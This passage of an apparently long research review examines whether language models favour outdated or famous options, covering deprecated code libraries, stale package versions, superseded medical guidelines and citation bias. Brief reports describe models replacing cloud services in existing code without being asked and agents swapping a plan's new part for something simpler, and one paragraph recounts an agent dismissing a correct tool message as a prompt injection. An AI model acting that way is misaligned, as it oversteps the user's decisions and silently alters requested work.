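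The original prompt may also have contributed. It asked for code that was "secure, popular, and up-to-date", and the most popular time zone library may not have been the most up-to-date one. The label "obsolete" is also debatable for other libraries on the list, such as Twisted, a networking framework with no direct replacement, and pickle, a standard Python module for saving data that can store kinds of objects its safer alternatives can't.

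Models kept the old library more often when the question named it. They chose the replacement 82% to 87% of the time when the question described only the task, and 48% to 66% when it mentioned the old library. Someone who asks how to do something in a particular library usually wants an answer that uses it, so part of this difference comes from models doing what the user asked. But a user who names a library without knowing it is obsolete is less likely to find out.

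### Popular tools when nothing requires them

The studies above all examine something that maintainers or developers had begun to replace. Twist and colleagues also looked at choices where several current options would work. Their eight models often wrote Python for projects where they had recommended other languages, and none used Rust, a fast language designed for memory safety, to start any of the five high-performance projects. In a separate set of 525 small tasks, 305 had reference solutions that did not need NumPy, a library for numerical work, but models used it in answers to 192 of those 305.

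The NumPy result is clearer evidence of overuse than of harm. The main prompt told the models to use an outside library, although other wordings produced similar preferences. Each model used 32 to 39 different libraries across all the tasks, which Twist and colleagues also see as a lack of diversity, but the reference solutions used 34, so the models were about as varied by that measure.

A model's default can even override a decision the user has already made. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models favored certain cloud companies and sometimes replaced the services in existing code without being asked.

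Newer models don't always prefer established tools. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) recorded 2,430 tool choices by Anthropic's coding agent, using three Claude models and 20 categories, such as databases. The notes published with the data, Amplifying's *claude code picks*, describe Sonnet 4.5 as favoring established tools and the later Opus 4.6 as favoring newer ones. A follow-up, Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, reports that for connecting JavaScript programs to databases, a Claude Fable model chose Drizzle over the older Prisma by 13 to 1.

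Fourteen choices is a very small sample, and nobody tested which tool suited the projects better, but the result counts against the idea that a model's favorite must be the oldest option. Apart from the question of age, the same model converged on single tools in some categories. It chose GitHub Actions every time it named a tool for automated testing and release, and Stripe every time it named one for payments. It also wrote its own code instead of using an existing tool in 21% of cases, up from 11% two model generations earlier, so a falling share for established tools doesn't necessarily mean a rising share for new ones.

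### Loud and silent failures

The harm from outdated code depends on whether anyone notices it. Some outdated code stops with an error, for example because it calls a function that no longer exists. An agent that runs its own code gets the error message and can look for the replacement. Other outdated code still runs but is slower, less safe or harder to maintain than it should be. Cipollone and colleagues point out that nothing prompts an agent to search in such cases, because the model doesn't detect that its knowledge is out of date.

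A call to a deprecated function can go unnoticed because it still works, perhaps with a warning, until someone upgrades the library and it breaks. Many of these calls stay in place for a long time. Wang, Huang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that developers eventually updated only 22% of outdated calls.

Old library versions cause both kinds of failure. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten models answer 1,000 Stack Overflow questions and write a version number beside each library they used. The models typically chose versions 9 to 31 months older than their own training cutoffs. They also agreed with one another. For NumPy, 43% of the version numbers they gave were 1.24.3.

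Many of the failures were easy to detect. In a fresh installation of Python 3.12, released in October 2023, only 20% to 63% of the answers passed a check that their libraries installed and matched the code. Most of the others failed because their libraries would not install together, which an agent would discover within seconds.

The security problems caused no visible errors. In one example, a model chose version 41.0.3 of the cryptography library, which installs and runs normally but has seven publicly known vulnerabilities. Across the ten models, 37% to 56% of the answers included at least one vulnerable version. In 72% to 91% of cases, the vulnerability had become public before the model's cutoff, so an early cutoff does not explain those cases. The model may have learned the version number, which appears in many projects, without learning the security notice.

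These rates overstate how often a newer version would have prevented a vulnerability. The researchers included only libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability, and three-quarters of the questions dated from 2020 to 2022. In a second test format, the models listed the libraries in a separate file. GPT-5.4 gave no version for 94% of them, and the researchers assumed the latest release in those cases. Even with that assumption, 28% of its answers included a known vulnerability, compared with 46% when it wrote the version numbers itself. The 18-point difference is a better estimate of the effect of its old versions than the full 46%.

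### What current agents do

The best evidence on current coding agents comes from Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, who built a tool that blocks outdated library versions. To see how often agents need it, they first ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash without the tool. Each agent attempted 60 tasks three times. The tasks asked for a feature and never mentioned a library. They covered six ecosystems (collections of software packages with their own ways of declaring versions). The researchers counted a version as stale if the agent's declaration would not fetch the latest release.

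| Ecosystem | Stale runs, Opus 5.5 | Stale runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions (automated workflows) | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| All | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |

Results differed more between ecosystems than between the agents. For JavaScript and Python, the agents mostly ran a command that finds and installs the latest release, so the model's memory of version numbers hardly mattered. GitHub Actions has no such command, so both agents wrote version numbers from memory, such as version 4 of a common component whose latest release was 7.0.1, and every run was stale. Without GitHub Actions, the staleness rates fall to 10% for Opus 5.5 and 22% for DeepSeek.

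Much of the gap between Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek on Maven comes from how often they looked up packages. Opus 5.5 checked the official index of Java packages in 24 of 30 runs and DeepSeek in 14. But looking up a package doesn't guarantee that an agent will use the latest version. In one run, DeepSeek saw that the latest release of a database connector was 26.7.0, the first under a new numbering scheme, and still chose 9.7.0 "for predictability".

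DeepSeek sometimes also rejected correct information because it was newer than its training data. When the blocking tool was switched on, its message named the release to use. In 9 of 30 GitHub Actions runs, DeepSeek suspected that this message was a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an agent reads. In one case it reasoned that version 7 did not exist. Opus 5.5 raised no such suspicion, but its software had instructed it to treat these messages as coming from the user, so the two agents were not tested under quite the same conditions.

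A stale version is also not always a worse one. Some of the old versions were chosen deliberately. Both agents, for example, picked an early release of the programming language Kotlin because the project had to run on Java 7. An older workflow component may also do its job well. No one gave the same 60 tasks to human programmers for comparison. Sharma and colleagues cite a study in which 81.5% of software systems had outdated libraries, but those libraries could have been current when the developers first chose them, whereas the agents' choices were already out of date when they made them.

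These results make the older rates a weaker guide to today's assistants. The 70% to 90% from 2024 comes from models that wrote a single line from the code above it, without running anything or reading documentation, so we shouldn't expect Opus 5.5 to use deprecated functions that often. The newer tests do support the earlier findings that models know recent versions less well than old ones and that knowing about a newer option doesn't ensure they use it. But none of these tests uses a 2026 agent to repeat the comparison between old and current code. Many real tasks, including those in research projects built on older code, begin in an existing codebase, where the 2024 study found models most likely to use deprecated functions.

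## Do models repeat medical advice that has been superseded?

Models sometimes repeat superseded medical advice, but on questions about real guideline changes they usually choose the current recommendation. When a model reads the new guideline while answering, it nearly always identifies the change but often omits part of it. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) warns that "models can favor whatever is most prevalent in the training data", which includes a lot of outdated guidance. That is plausible, but no medical study has yet isolated prevalence as the cause of outdated answers.

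### How an official update settles the answer

Researchers can test whether a model repeats superseded advice by taking two versions of a clinical guideline or systematic review, finding a point on which they differ, and checking which version the model follows. A clinical guideline is a set of recommendations from a professional or public body, and a systematic review gathers and weighs the studies on one question. Both carry dates, and their publishers revise them, so old advice is easy to tell from new.

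*Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes a change in lung cancer staging, the classification doctors use to choose a treatment. A patient might have a 3.5 cm tumor, cancer in several groups of lymph nodes in the middle of the chest on the same side, and no distant spread. The eighth edition of the staging manual, which applied to lung cancer through 2024, did not distinguish between one affected group of these nodes and several. It put this patient in stage IIIA, for which doctors might well plan preparatory treatment followed by surgery. The ninth edition, in force since January 1, 2025, makes the distinction and puts the patient in stage IIIB, for which the usual treatment is chemotherapy and radiation together, then further drugs, without surgery. A model that still applies the eighth edition could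 steer the patient toward chest surgery that may not help.

If a model answers "stage IIIA", asking it about the ninth edition would show whether it can state the new rule. Even if it can, someone would still have to count how often each rule appears in the training corpus to show that frequency caused the first answer.

Some revisions leave the old advice partly valid. For advanced lung cancer with a mutation in the HER2 gene, US guidelines used to recommend standard drug treatment first. They now recommend starting with either standard treatment or zongertinib, a drug that targets the mutation. A model that names only the standard treatment gives an incomplete but not dangerous answer.

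The outdated advice in such a test also has to be real. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, paired current recommendations with invented outdated versions. This can show whether a model resists bad advice in a prompt, but not whether it prefers advice that appeared more often in its training data, because the invented advice didn't appear there.

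### Reviews that changed their conclusions

Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, used reviews from Cochrane, an international organization that produces systematic reviews and updates many of them. In abstracts published from 2000 to January 2024, they found 1,535 questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once, and the conclusion had changed for 512 of these. GPT-4o mini turned each review's objective into a question and labeled its conclusion as supported, refuted or not enough information. Two annotators, one a physician, checked and corrected the labels for all 512 questions. Eight models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and two with extra training on biomedical papers, answered the questions from stored knowledge.

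The models gave the outdated label 32.0% to 40.6% of the time. This is weak evidence that they repeat superseded advice, because random guessing among the three labels would give the outdated one a third of the time. A model that always answered "not enough information" would give the outdated label 46% of the time, since that was the older label for 237 of the 512 questions, so a cautious model would be hard to distinguish from an outdated one. On a score that weights the three labels equally, six of the models matched the old labels slightly better than the new ones, while Llama 3.3 matched the new ones clearly better. The models did little better than guessing on these questions.

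Vladika and colleagues asked Mistral 24B, a model from January 2025, whether probiotics reduce the risk of necrotizing enterocolitis, a severe bowel disease, in very premature babies. The model said that they can and cited a 2014 Cochrane review. That review strongly supported giving probiotics, but its 2023 update rated the evidence as low to moderate certainty and called for more large trials. The update did not conclude that probiotics fail, but the model was wrong to present the question as settled based on an obsolete review.

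Vladika and colleagues also checked whether older reviews appear more often in training text. They searched Dolma, the open corpus used to train OLMo 2, for the title of each of the 16,501 reviews in their full collection. The typical number of matches fell almost steadily from the earliest publication year to the latest, as one would expect if text about a review accumulates over time.

But OLMo 2 gave the outdated label less often than any other model in the study, and it matched the newer labels slightly better than the older ones. The search also compared reviews from different years, not old and new versions of the same review. Those versions often share a title, so counting titles can't separate them, and a mention of the title doesn't show which conclusion the surrounding text repeats. The search supports the claim that old reviews are common in the corpus, but it doesn't connect their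 frequency to any model's answers.

### Guideline questions without the guideline

Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 multiple-choice questions for *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, each about a point on which two versions of a real guideline differed. The options were the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know". Each question named the year of the current guideline.

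GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and the outdated one 15.1%. It chose the two wrong answers 2.9% of the time combined, so it chose the outdated answer about ten times as often as the average wrong one. When GPT-5 erred, it was usually repeating advice that had once been recommended. But when it chose one of the two real recommendations, it chose the current one more than four times out of five.

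Accuracy declined gradually as guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the models' knowledge cutoffs. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in training text, but they did not count how often they appear. Thin coverage could cause this decline simply because the models had not learned the newer advice, even if they did not favor older advice. The questions also give the models an advantage because some of the "current" guidelines date from as early as 2008, so the current advice has often had years to spread.

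In a second test, Guan and colleagues showed models the old and new statements separately and asked, for every year from 2000 to 2026, whether they agreed with each statement according to the guideline in force that year. If models strongly favored old advice by default, they should often have accepted the old statement and rejected the new one regardless of the year. GPT-5 never did this, and GPT-4.1 did it in 5% of cases. They stuck to the new statement in 13% and 22% of cases, respectively. Mostly, their answers changed from year to year with no coherent pattern. But because the questions included the newer advice, the test could miss a preference for old advice that appears only when the newer advice isn't mentioned.

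Huang and colleagues tested models on lung cancer questions whose answer key came from 2024 guidelines. Experts found that only 43.8% of those answers still agreed with the latest guidelines. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the old key on 85.1% of the questions and GPT-5.4 on 82.1%. Even if Gemini answered every unchanged question correctly, it must have given the old answer to at least 73% of the changed ones. The minimum is 68% for GPT-5.4 and 12% for Claude Opus 4.6, which matched the old key on 50.6% of the questions.

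Those minimums can be calculated from the published scores, but their cause is unclear. Some revisions may have come after the models' training cutoffs. Some old answers may still be acceptable, as in the HER2 case. Questions written from the 2024 guidelines may also not have offered the new advice as an option.

### With the new guideline in front of the model

Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, designed a test that varies how much a model sees. They started from Guan and colleagues' collection of guidelines and extracted 1,709 changed recommendations. They then defined three conditions:

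| Condition | What the model received | What it had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | The clinical topic | Give the current recommendation |
| Prior-only | The topic, the earlier recommendation and its year | Give the current recommendation |
| Full evidence | All of the above, plus evidence from the updated guideline and its year | Update the earlier recommendation |

Comparing the first two conditions would show whether seeing old advice makes a model more likely to repeat it, as seeing old code does in programming. Comparing the last two would show how much the new evidence helps. But even a large improvement would not show whether the model lacked the new advice or knew it and favored the old advice because it had appeared more often in training, since the evidence could help in either case. Distinguishing these explanations would require a fourth condition that tells the model the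 guideline has changed but not how.

The article gives scores only for full evidence, so it does not compare conditions. *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* reports a very small comparison, in which GPT-4 recommended treatment for five hepatitis B cases where the World Health Organization's 2015 and 2024 guidelines differ. Its recommendations agreed with the 2024 guidelines 51% of the time when it relied on stored knowledge and 91% when it could read them. The test took place only days after the new guidelines came out, so the model's stored knowledge did not include them.

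When given the full evidence, Zeng and colleagues' main model, the small Qwen3-4B, reflected the change in 90.8% of its answers. Only 80.2% were clinically correct, and 58.5% included every important part of the revision. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the 14 models tested, scored 98.0%, 91.6% and 77.9% on the same measures.

Repeating old advice explains little of this shortfall. Only 5.9% of Qwen3-4B's answers kept superseded content, which is at most about one in seven of its incomplete answers. More often, the model dropped a condition, covered only part of the change or misstated the strength of the recommendation. Instructing the model to put the new evidence first reduced the answers with superseded content to 4.3%, but raised the share of complete answers only from 58.5% to 59.3%. Superseded content remained most often when a revision adjusted existing advice. It appeared in 10.7%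 of answers when the strength or certainty of a recommendation had changed, compared with 3.0% when the recommendation was entirely new.

The omissions can matter to patients. Two physicians judged 300 of Qwen3-4B's answers and found 144 incomplete, of which 61 were also clinically incorrect. Some of the omissions may be due to the test itself, because the model was prompted for a concise recommendation but graded on whether it included every important detail. Consistent with this, longer recommendations were less likely to be reproduced in full.

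Models also fail to apply guidelines when no older version is involved. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 32,155 recommendations. The models recognized 71% to 90% of them when a conversation already contained the advice, but followed only 22% to 63% when they had to give the advice themselves. A study that counts every departure from current guidelines as outdated advice would therefore overstate how often models repeat superseded advice.

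### Training on the contrast between old and new

Huang and colleagues tried to correct a model's outdated advice by training it on pairs of answers. They asked Qwen3-4B whether current recommendations from US cancer guidelines were correct. When the model rejected one, they recorded the alternative it preferred and an explanation of the difference. They turned this material into 2,530 training items in each of four question formats and trained a separate copy of the model on each format.

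The best training format gave the model several patients and one shared list of possible answers, so it had to work out which advice fitted which patient. This format raised accuracy on 1,992 cancer staging cases from 57.6% to 64.8%, close to the 65.1% that GPT-5.4 scored without this training. The other three formats reached 61.5% to 62.7%.

This shows that a small model can improve with fairly little training, but not that contrasting old and new answers caused the improvement. All four formats included both, so no copy of the model was trained on the new advice alone. The "old" answers were whatever the model preferred, so some may never have been official guidance.

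Much of the gain may also come from getting better at staging in general. Accuracy rose by 7.9 percentage points on cases whose staging rules had changed often, but it also rose by 6.3 points on the rest. The cases that test updating most directly are those where using an earlier rule would change the patient's stage. There were only about 50 of these, and accuracy on them rose from 56% to 62%, or about three more correct answers.

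### Research has no official update

The same kind of test could work for research methods, but there is no official answer key for them. When a group publishes a paper introducing a method, it is usually arguing for its own work, and other researchers may dispute its claims for years.

Even in medicine, publication dates can't determine which answer is correct. In 2024, European urology guidelines recommended that doctors consider sacituzumab govitecan, a drug for advanced urothelial cancer, which mostly affects the bladder. The 2025 version dropped the recommendation after the drug lost its US approval for that cancer. A model that simply favored the newer treatment would have given the wrong answer.

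Results on medical advice may also understate the problem in research. When an official body revises a guideline, other publications repeat the new advice and often state that it replaces the old. A better research method may be described only in the paper that introduced it, so models would have less text to learn about the change from.

These studies also don't report how practicing doctors answer the same questions, so they can't show whether models repeat old advice more than doctors do. The full-evidence result may be the more useful warning for research. A model that reads a paper on a new method may adopt its name and main idea but omit a condition the method needs to work. Zeng and colleagues could detect such omissions because they could compare the models' answers with the official text. A researcher trying a new method might notice the omission only when the experiment fails, and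 might then blame the method.

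## Do models cite older and more famous papers than researchers do?

When models name papers from memory, they choose much more famous ones than researchers do. In fast-moving fields they also choose older ones, partly because they don't know recent work. Unlike the medical studies, citation studies have a human baseline, because every published paper lists the earlier work its authors chose.

Papers that already have many citations tend to attract more, partly because people come across them more often. The sociologist Robert K. Merton named this the Matthew effect, after the Gospel of Matthew. Suppose two equally good papers have 100 and 10 citations, and new authors choose between them in proportion to those counts. After another 110 citations, the papers will have about 200 and 20, so the gap will have grown from 90 to about 180.

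Language models could strengthen this effect, because the titles of famous papers appear more often in training text. *ChatGPT cites the most-cited articles and journals* (2023) raised this possibility early on for environmental science. Researchers usually test it by removing the references from published papers and having a model suggest replacements.

### Filling in missing references

*Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 on 166 machine learning papers that appeared online after the model's knowledge cutoff. GPT-4 received each paper's abstract and introduction, with the citations replaced by anonymous markers, and had to suggest a reference for each marker without a search tool.

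GPT-4 suggested far more famous papers than the researchers cited, though the two sets were similar in where the papers had appeared and how they cited one another. About 64% of GPT-4's suggestions were real papers, and these had a median citation count 1,326 higher than the researchers' references. The gap remained after controls for publication year, title length, number of authors and venue. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 also favored highly cited papers.

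Some of this gap could come from excluding GPT-4's invented references. The researchers had tended to cite less famous papers in those places, so the real suggestions came disproportionately from places where they had cited more famous ones. But when Algaba and colleagues compared the real suggestions with only the papers the researchers had cited in the same places, the median citation counts still differed by 1,257.

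The experiment does not show why GPT-4 favored famous papers. The model may have been unable to recall the less famous alternatives, which would be a knowledge gap rather than a preference for frequently mentioned papers.

*How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, covering fields from medicine to philosophy. The team gave GPT-4o the abstracts and publication details of 10,000 papers from 1999 to 2021 and asked it to suggest as many references for each paper as the original had. Only 43% of the roughly 275,000 suggestions matched real papers. Of these matches, about 90% were among the most cited tenth of papers from their field and year, and over 60% were in the top hundredth, more than twice the rate in the papers' original reference lists.

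GPT-4o's real suggestions were still more highly cited when the comparison included only the most famous papers in each original reference list. The model also gave 29% of its real suggestions for more than one paper, though some repetition is normal because researchers' lists overlap too.

Newer models also favor highly cited papers. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references in four fields, including biomedicine and structural engineering. The real papers they named had median citation counts of 359 to 1,132, depending on the model, while the typical paper in those fields has 50 to 100 citations.

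That comparison makes the models look more biased than they are. Researchers also cite papers more famous than the typical one, and Naser had no reference lists by researchers to compare with. The prompts asked for either "seminal and foundational" or "recent and influential" work, and both descriptions favor famous papers.

The same audit suggests that models that invent fewer references may cite more famous papers. GPT-5 mini invented 11% of its references, compared with 45% for the older GPT-4o mini, and its real references had a higher median citation count (1,036 against 743). Claude Haiku 4.5 invented more references than Haiku 3.5 and cited less famous work. A model may avoid inventing references by naming only papers it recalls well, which would mostly be famous ones. GPT-5 mini gave fewer than half as many references as GPT-4o mini, which fits this explanation, but two pairs of models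 are too few to establish it.

### Older papers where researchers cite rivals

In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' preferences depend on the reason for citing a paper. They used 1,746 papers from three 2025 conferences on natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. These papers contained 63,944 sentences with citations and 132,913 citation slots, one for each work cited. All the papers appeared after the six models' training cutoffs, so the models could not have memorized the papers' reference lists.

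For each test, the researchers deleted one sentence that contained citations. They showed the model the sentences before and after it, the section heading, and the paper's title, venue and year. The model had to write a replacement sentence and name as many real papers as the original cited.

Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, then labeled the purpose of each original and replacement sentence without seeing the titles of the cited papers. It labeled a citation as supporting if it provides evidence or methods that agree with the paper's argument, contrasting if it names a competing method or a finding that the paper disputes, and mentioning if it gives background.

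Liu and colleagues looked up every cited work in Dimensions, a database of publications. They found 87% of the researchers' references but only 40% to 82% of the models', depending on the model, and left out the rest. Most of the missing titles they sampled from two models were either made up or garbled versions of real titles.

For citations with the same purpose, DeepSeek-V3.2 chose papers about 4.5 times as highly cited as the researchers' choices, the largest gap of any model. GPT-5.1's choices were about 3.6 times as highly cited. The models' preference for highly cited papers was strongest in supporting citations and much weaker in contrasting ones, where Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-72B chose less cited papers than the researchers did.

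Of the papers researchers cited, the ones they cited for contrast were the newest and least famous, with an average age of 2.25 years. The papers models cited for contrast were 1.6 to 3.3 years older. This matters because a paper cited for contrast often presents the method that a new one has to outperform, and outperforming an old method may be weak evidence that the new one is good.

Contrasting citations still had the largest age gap in all six models when Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison using only works from before 2024, cited by both researchers and models. The gap was 0.4 to 1.0 years larger than the gap for other citations. They used this cutoff because a model could cite older competing work if it doesn't know the newer work. A paper from 2025 will often contrast itself with work from 2024 or 2025, some of which appeared after the models' training data ended.

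The cutoff therefore cannot explain the whole pattern. But the check measures only how much larger the gap is for contrasting citations, so it doesn't show how much of the original 1.6 to 3.3 years remains. A model may also not know a paper from before 2024. *LLMLagBench* showed that a model's reliable knowledge can end well before its declared cutoff. A better check would ask each model to describe the paper the researchers cited, then examine only the cases where it can.

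### Criticism turns into agreement

The models also wrote fewer critical sentences. Researchers' citations were contrasting 19% of the time, compared with 11% to 17% for the models. When a researcher's sentence was contrasting, the model's replacement was contrasting in only 35% to 51% of cases and supporting in 13% to 31%. Models replaced supporting sentences with contrasting ones less often, in 4% to 8% of cases.

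In one example, a paper discussed theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think and want. The deleted sentence cited a 2024 study as evidence that language models lack a working version of this ability. GPT-5.1 instead cited a 2023 paper suggesting that the ability may have emerged in them.

It is not surprising that the models missed some criticism, since they had to guess what the deleted sentence argued, while the researchers already knew. People guessing from the same clues would also miss some disagreements, but Liu and colleagues did not test this. They gave GPT-5.1 more text for 600 sentences, and its share of contrasting citations stayed at 10% to 11% even when it saw the whole paragraph and the abstract. The labeling model doesn't explain the drop either, because the contrasting share also fell, from 26% to 18% by majority vote, when three people labeled 77 of GPT-5.1's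 replacements and the originals.

Web search did not increase GPT-5.1's share of contrasting citations. In a set of 599 sentences, a third of which originally had contrasting citations, the model produced 10.9% contrasting citations from memory and 10.2% with live search. The test measured only the purpose of the citations, so it doesn't show whether search led the model to newer or less famous papers, as a search tool that favors new pages might.

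### Do models prefer recent papers instead?

Some earlier work appears to contradict these results, but most of the conflict disappears when real references are separated from invented ones. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) summarizes the experiments by Algaba and colleagues as showing that models strongly favor "more recent works", and the abstract of the 10,000-paper study describes the same preference.

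| Study | Age of the models' real references | Age of their invented references |
|---|---|---|
| Algaba and colleagues, 166 machine learning papers | Older than researchers' | Closer to researchers' |
| Algaba and colleagues, 10,000 papers in many fields | Same median year as researchers' | Newer than researchers' |
| Naser, ten models | Not compared with researchers' | 1.2 years newer than the real ones, on average |
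| Liu and colleagues, 1,746 NLP papers | Older than researchers', especially when contrasting | Left out |

The apparent preference for recent work comes from references to papers that don't exist, so it doesn't help anyone find recent research. Asking for newer work can make this worse. All ten models Naser tested invented references more often when asked for recent papers than when asked for seminal ones, by 19 percentage points overall.

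The real references still differ in age between studies, probably in large part because the studies chose different papers. The 10,000 papers date from 1999 to 2021, so GPT-4o's training data could include nearly all the literature they drew on. The machine learning and NLP papers were newer than the cutoffs of the main models tested, and researchers in those fields cite very recent work. The age gap between the models' citations and the researchers' therefore seems to open mainly near the cutoff, which suggests that missing or limited knowledge causes a good part of it. In the 10,000-paper study, GPT-4o cited too few papers from the latest years but also too few from before 2000, which a general preference for old work would not explain.

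### Researchers neglect old work

If a model cites older papers than researchers do, its citations are not necessarily worse, since researchers may overlook useful old work. *Citation Amnesia* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) examines how far back researchers in 20 fields cited between 1980 and 2023. In NLP, the share of citations to work more than ten years old peaked in 2015, then fell by 12.8%. In machine learning it fell by 5.5% from its peak, and the average across the 20 fields fell by 2.2% from its 2019 peak.

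Forgetting old work can make room for new ideas, but it can also lead researchers to reinvent existing methods. *Forgotten Knowledge* (2023) also reports that many of the most cited NLP papers of the past decade cite work from a narrow range of years. Those papers are widely read, so they may have encouraged other researchers to concentrate on recent work.

Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, disagree that this is a bias. They found that the average age of references in AI papers fell from more than 12 years in 2013 to less than 7 in 2022, and they attribute this to how quickly these fields produce new knowledge. Wahle and colleagues reply that the decline in NLP is almost as large after adjusting for the growing number of papers. But a field can publish more papers without making faster progress, so this adjustment doesn't settle the question.

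Publication years alone can't show whether a model or a researcher chose better papers. Citing an older paper for a background idea may credit the people who introduced it, but citing one as a competing method is more suspicious, because the comparison should use the strongest current method.

### Choosing from the same abstracts

The models in all these experiments had to recall papers from memory. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed models the papers instead. They collected 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a technique for training a small model to imitate a larger one. Each paper had between 50 and 500 citations, so the set excluded obscure papers and the field's classics.

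In each prompt, the researchers showed a model 30 of these papers, chosen at random, and asked it for a short review or position piece that cited at most ten. They kept the real titles and abstracts but made up the authors, shuffled the years and hid the citation counts. Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each answered 120 prompts.

The twelve most cited papers received 23.3% to 30.2% of the citations, but would have received 15.6% if the models had chosen at random. The models also mostly favored the same papers, even when they came from different companies. Combining all eleven models in equal shares removed only 28% of the excess overlap between reference lists, so using models from several companies would do little to broaden the range of papers cited.

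Eight experts completed 53 of the same prompts, and their citations were spread about as evenly as random choices would be. One expert completed 41 of the 53, so this baseline comes largely from one person. The even spread suggests that no ten papers were clearly the best choice, so the models' agreement looks more like a shared bias than good selection.

The models tended to favor papers on core methods over applied ones. For example, they often cited a paper on a general distillation technique and avoided one on 3D object detection. The year shown beside a paper had little effect on the choices of GPT-5 mini, the model the researchers studied most closely. Its preferences barely changed when other models rewrote every title and abstract, so it was not relying on familiar wording.

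GPT-5 mini could still have recognized a paper's ideas and learned in training that people often cite them. Alemohammad and colleagues leave open whether the shared preference comes from past citations or from a common view of what a citable paper looks like. So the experiment is strong evidence of convergence, but it doesn't show that models favor old or famous work when they can see the alternatives.

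### When AI-written papers join the pool

Alemohammad and colleagues then repeated the task for twelve rounds with eight of the eleven models. They excluded the Claude models, which did not keep to the ten-citation limit. After each round, the 120 papers a model had just written joined the pool it cited from next. By the last round, the pool held 1,440 papers, of which one in twelve was real.

The real papers' share of all citations fell from 100% to 15.6%, but by then they made up only about 8% of the papers the models saw. The models cited a real paper 33% of the times they saw one in the first round and 63% in the last. They cited AI-written papers at about the rate expected by chance.

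Part of the rise comes from competition, because a favored paper is more likely to get one of the ten places when fewer other favored papers appear beside it. Even within a single round, models cited the same real paper less often when it appeared with more real ones. The preference for real papers may also be justified, since they may be better.

Citations became more concentrated, mostly because choosing from a large pool of papers concentrates them even when the choice is random. In the last round, the most cited tenth of papers received 31.1% to 40.3% of the citations, and random choice would have given them 29.1%. The excess over chance was 2 to 11 percentage points, compared with 9 to 15 for the same eight models at the start, so repeated use did not strengthen the models' preference.

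The experiment also couldn't produce a feedback loop, because the researchers showed the models randomly chosen papers, so a citation never made a paper more visible. Outside the experiment, citations can make a paper more visible because search engines often use citation counts to rank papers, as Wahle and colleagues point out. Published reference lists also become training text for later models. To test the full loop, researchers would have to let each round's citations influence which papers they show the models next.

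### What reaches published papers

Models can affect the literature this way only if authors publish the citations that models suggest. Invented references show that some authors do, and they are much easier to trace to a model than real but overly famous ones. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) found a steep rise in nonexistent references from mid-2024, with small numbers spread across many papers. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) checked 56,381 papers from AI and computer security venues and found invalid citations in 1.6% of the papers from 2025, up from an average of 0.9% over the previous five years. In their survey of 94 researchers, 41.5% of authors admitted to copying reference entries without checking them.

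The best evidence from published work suggests that researchers cite slightly newer and less famous papers when they write with language models. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before formal publication. They used word patterns in the abstracts to estimate when each author began writing with a language model, then compared that author's citations before and after with those of nonusers. After adopting a model, authors cited work that was 0.38 years newer on average and about 2% less highly cited. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) also found that papers written with a model's help cited more references on a wider range of topics, but it cautions that a broader list isn't necessarily better.

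These results are compatible with the experiments. Most of the experiments made models work from memory, whereas many authors probably used a model to polish their prose and chose the references themselves, or found papers with an AI search tool. The data from Kusumegi and colleagues end in June 2024, before the arrival of AI research agents that find papers and write the reference list, so the authors they studied probably still chose most of what they cited. Kusumegi and colleagues also say they cannot establish cause, and authors who adopt new tools early may already have been moving to newer topics.

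## Which methods and ideas do models choose when they plan research?

Models that plan research choose from a narrower set of methods than researchers do, and different models narrow that set in similar ways. The evidence that they choose old methods is much weaker. In the most direct test so far, AI proposals repeated earlier work less often than new human papers did. However, agents carrying out a plan sometimes replace its new part with something simpler and more familiar.

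### A shorter list of tools

In *Thinking Like a Scientist?*, Carlon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract the research question from each of 1,000 recent computer science papers. They gave only that question to three AI assistants, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, and asked for suitable methods. They then compared the suggestions with the AI models, datasets and measures of success used in the papers' experiments.

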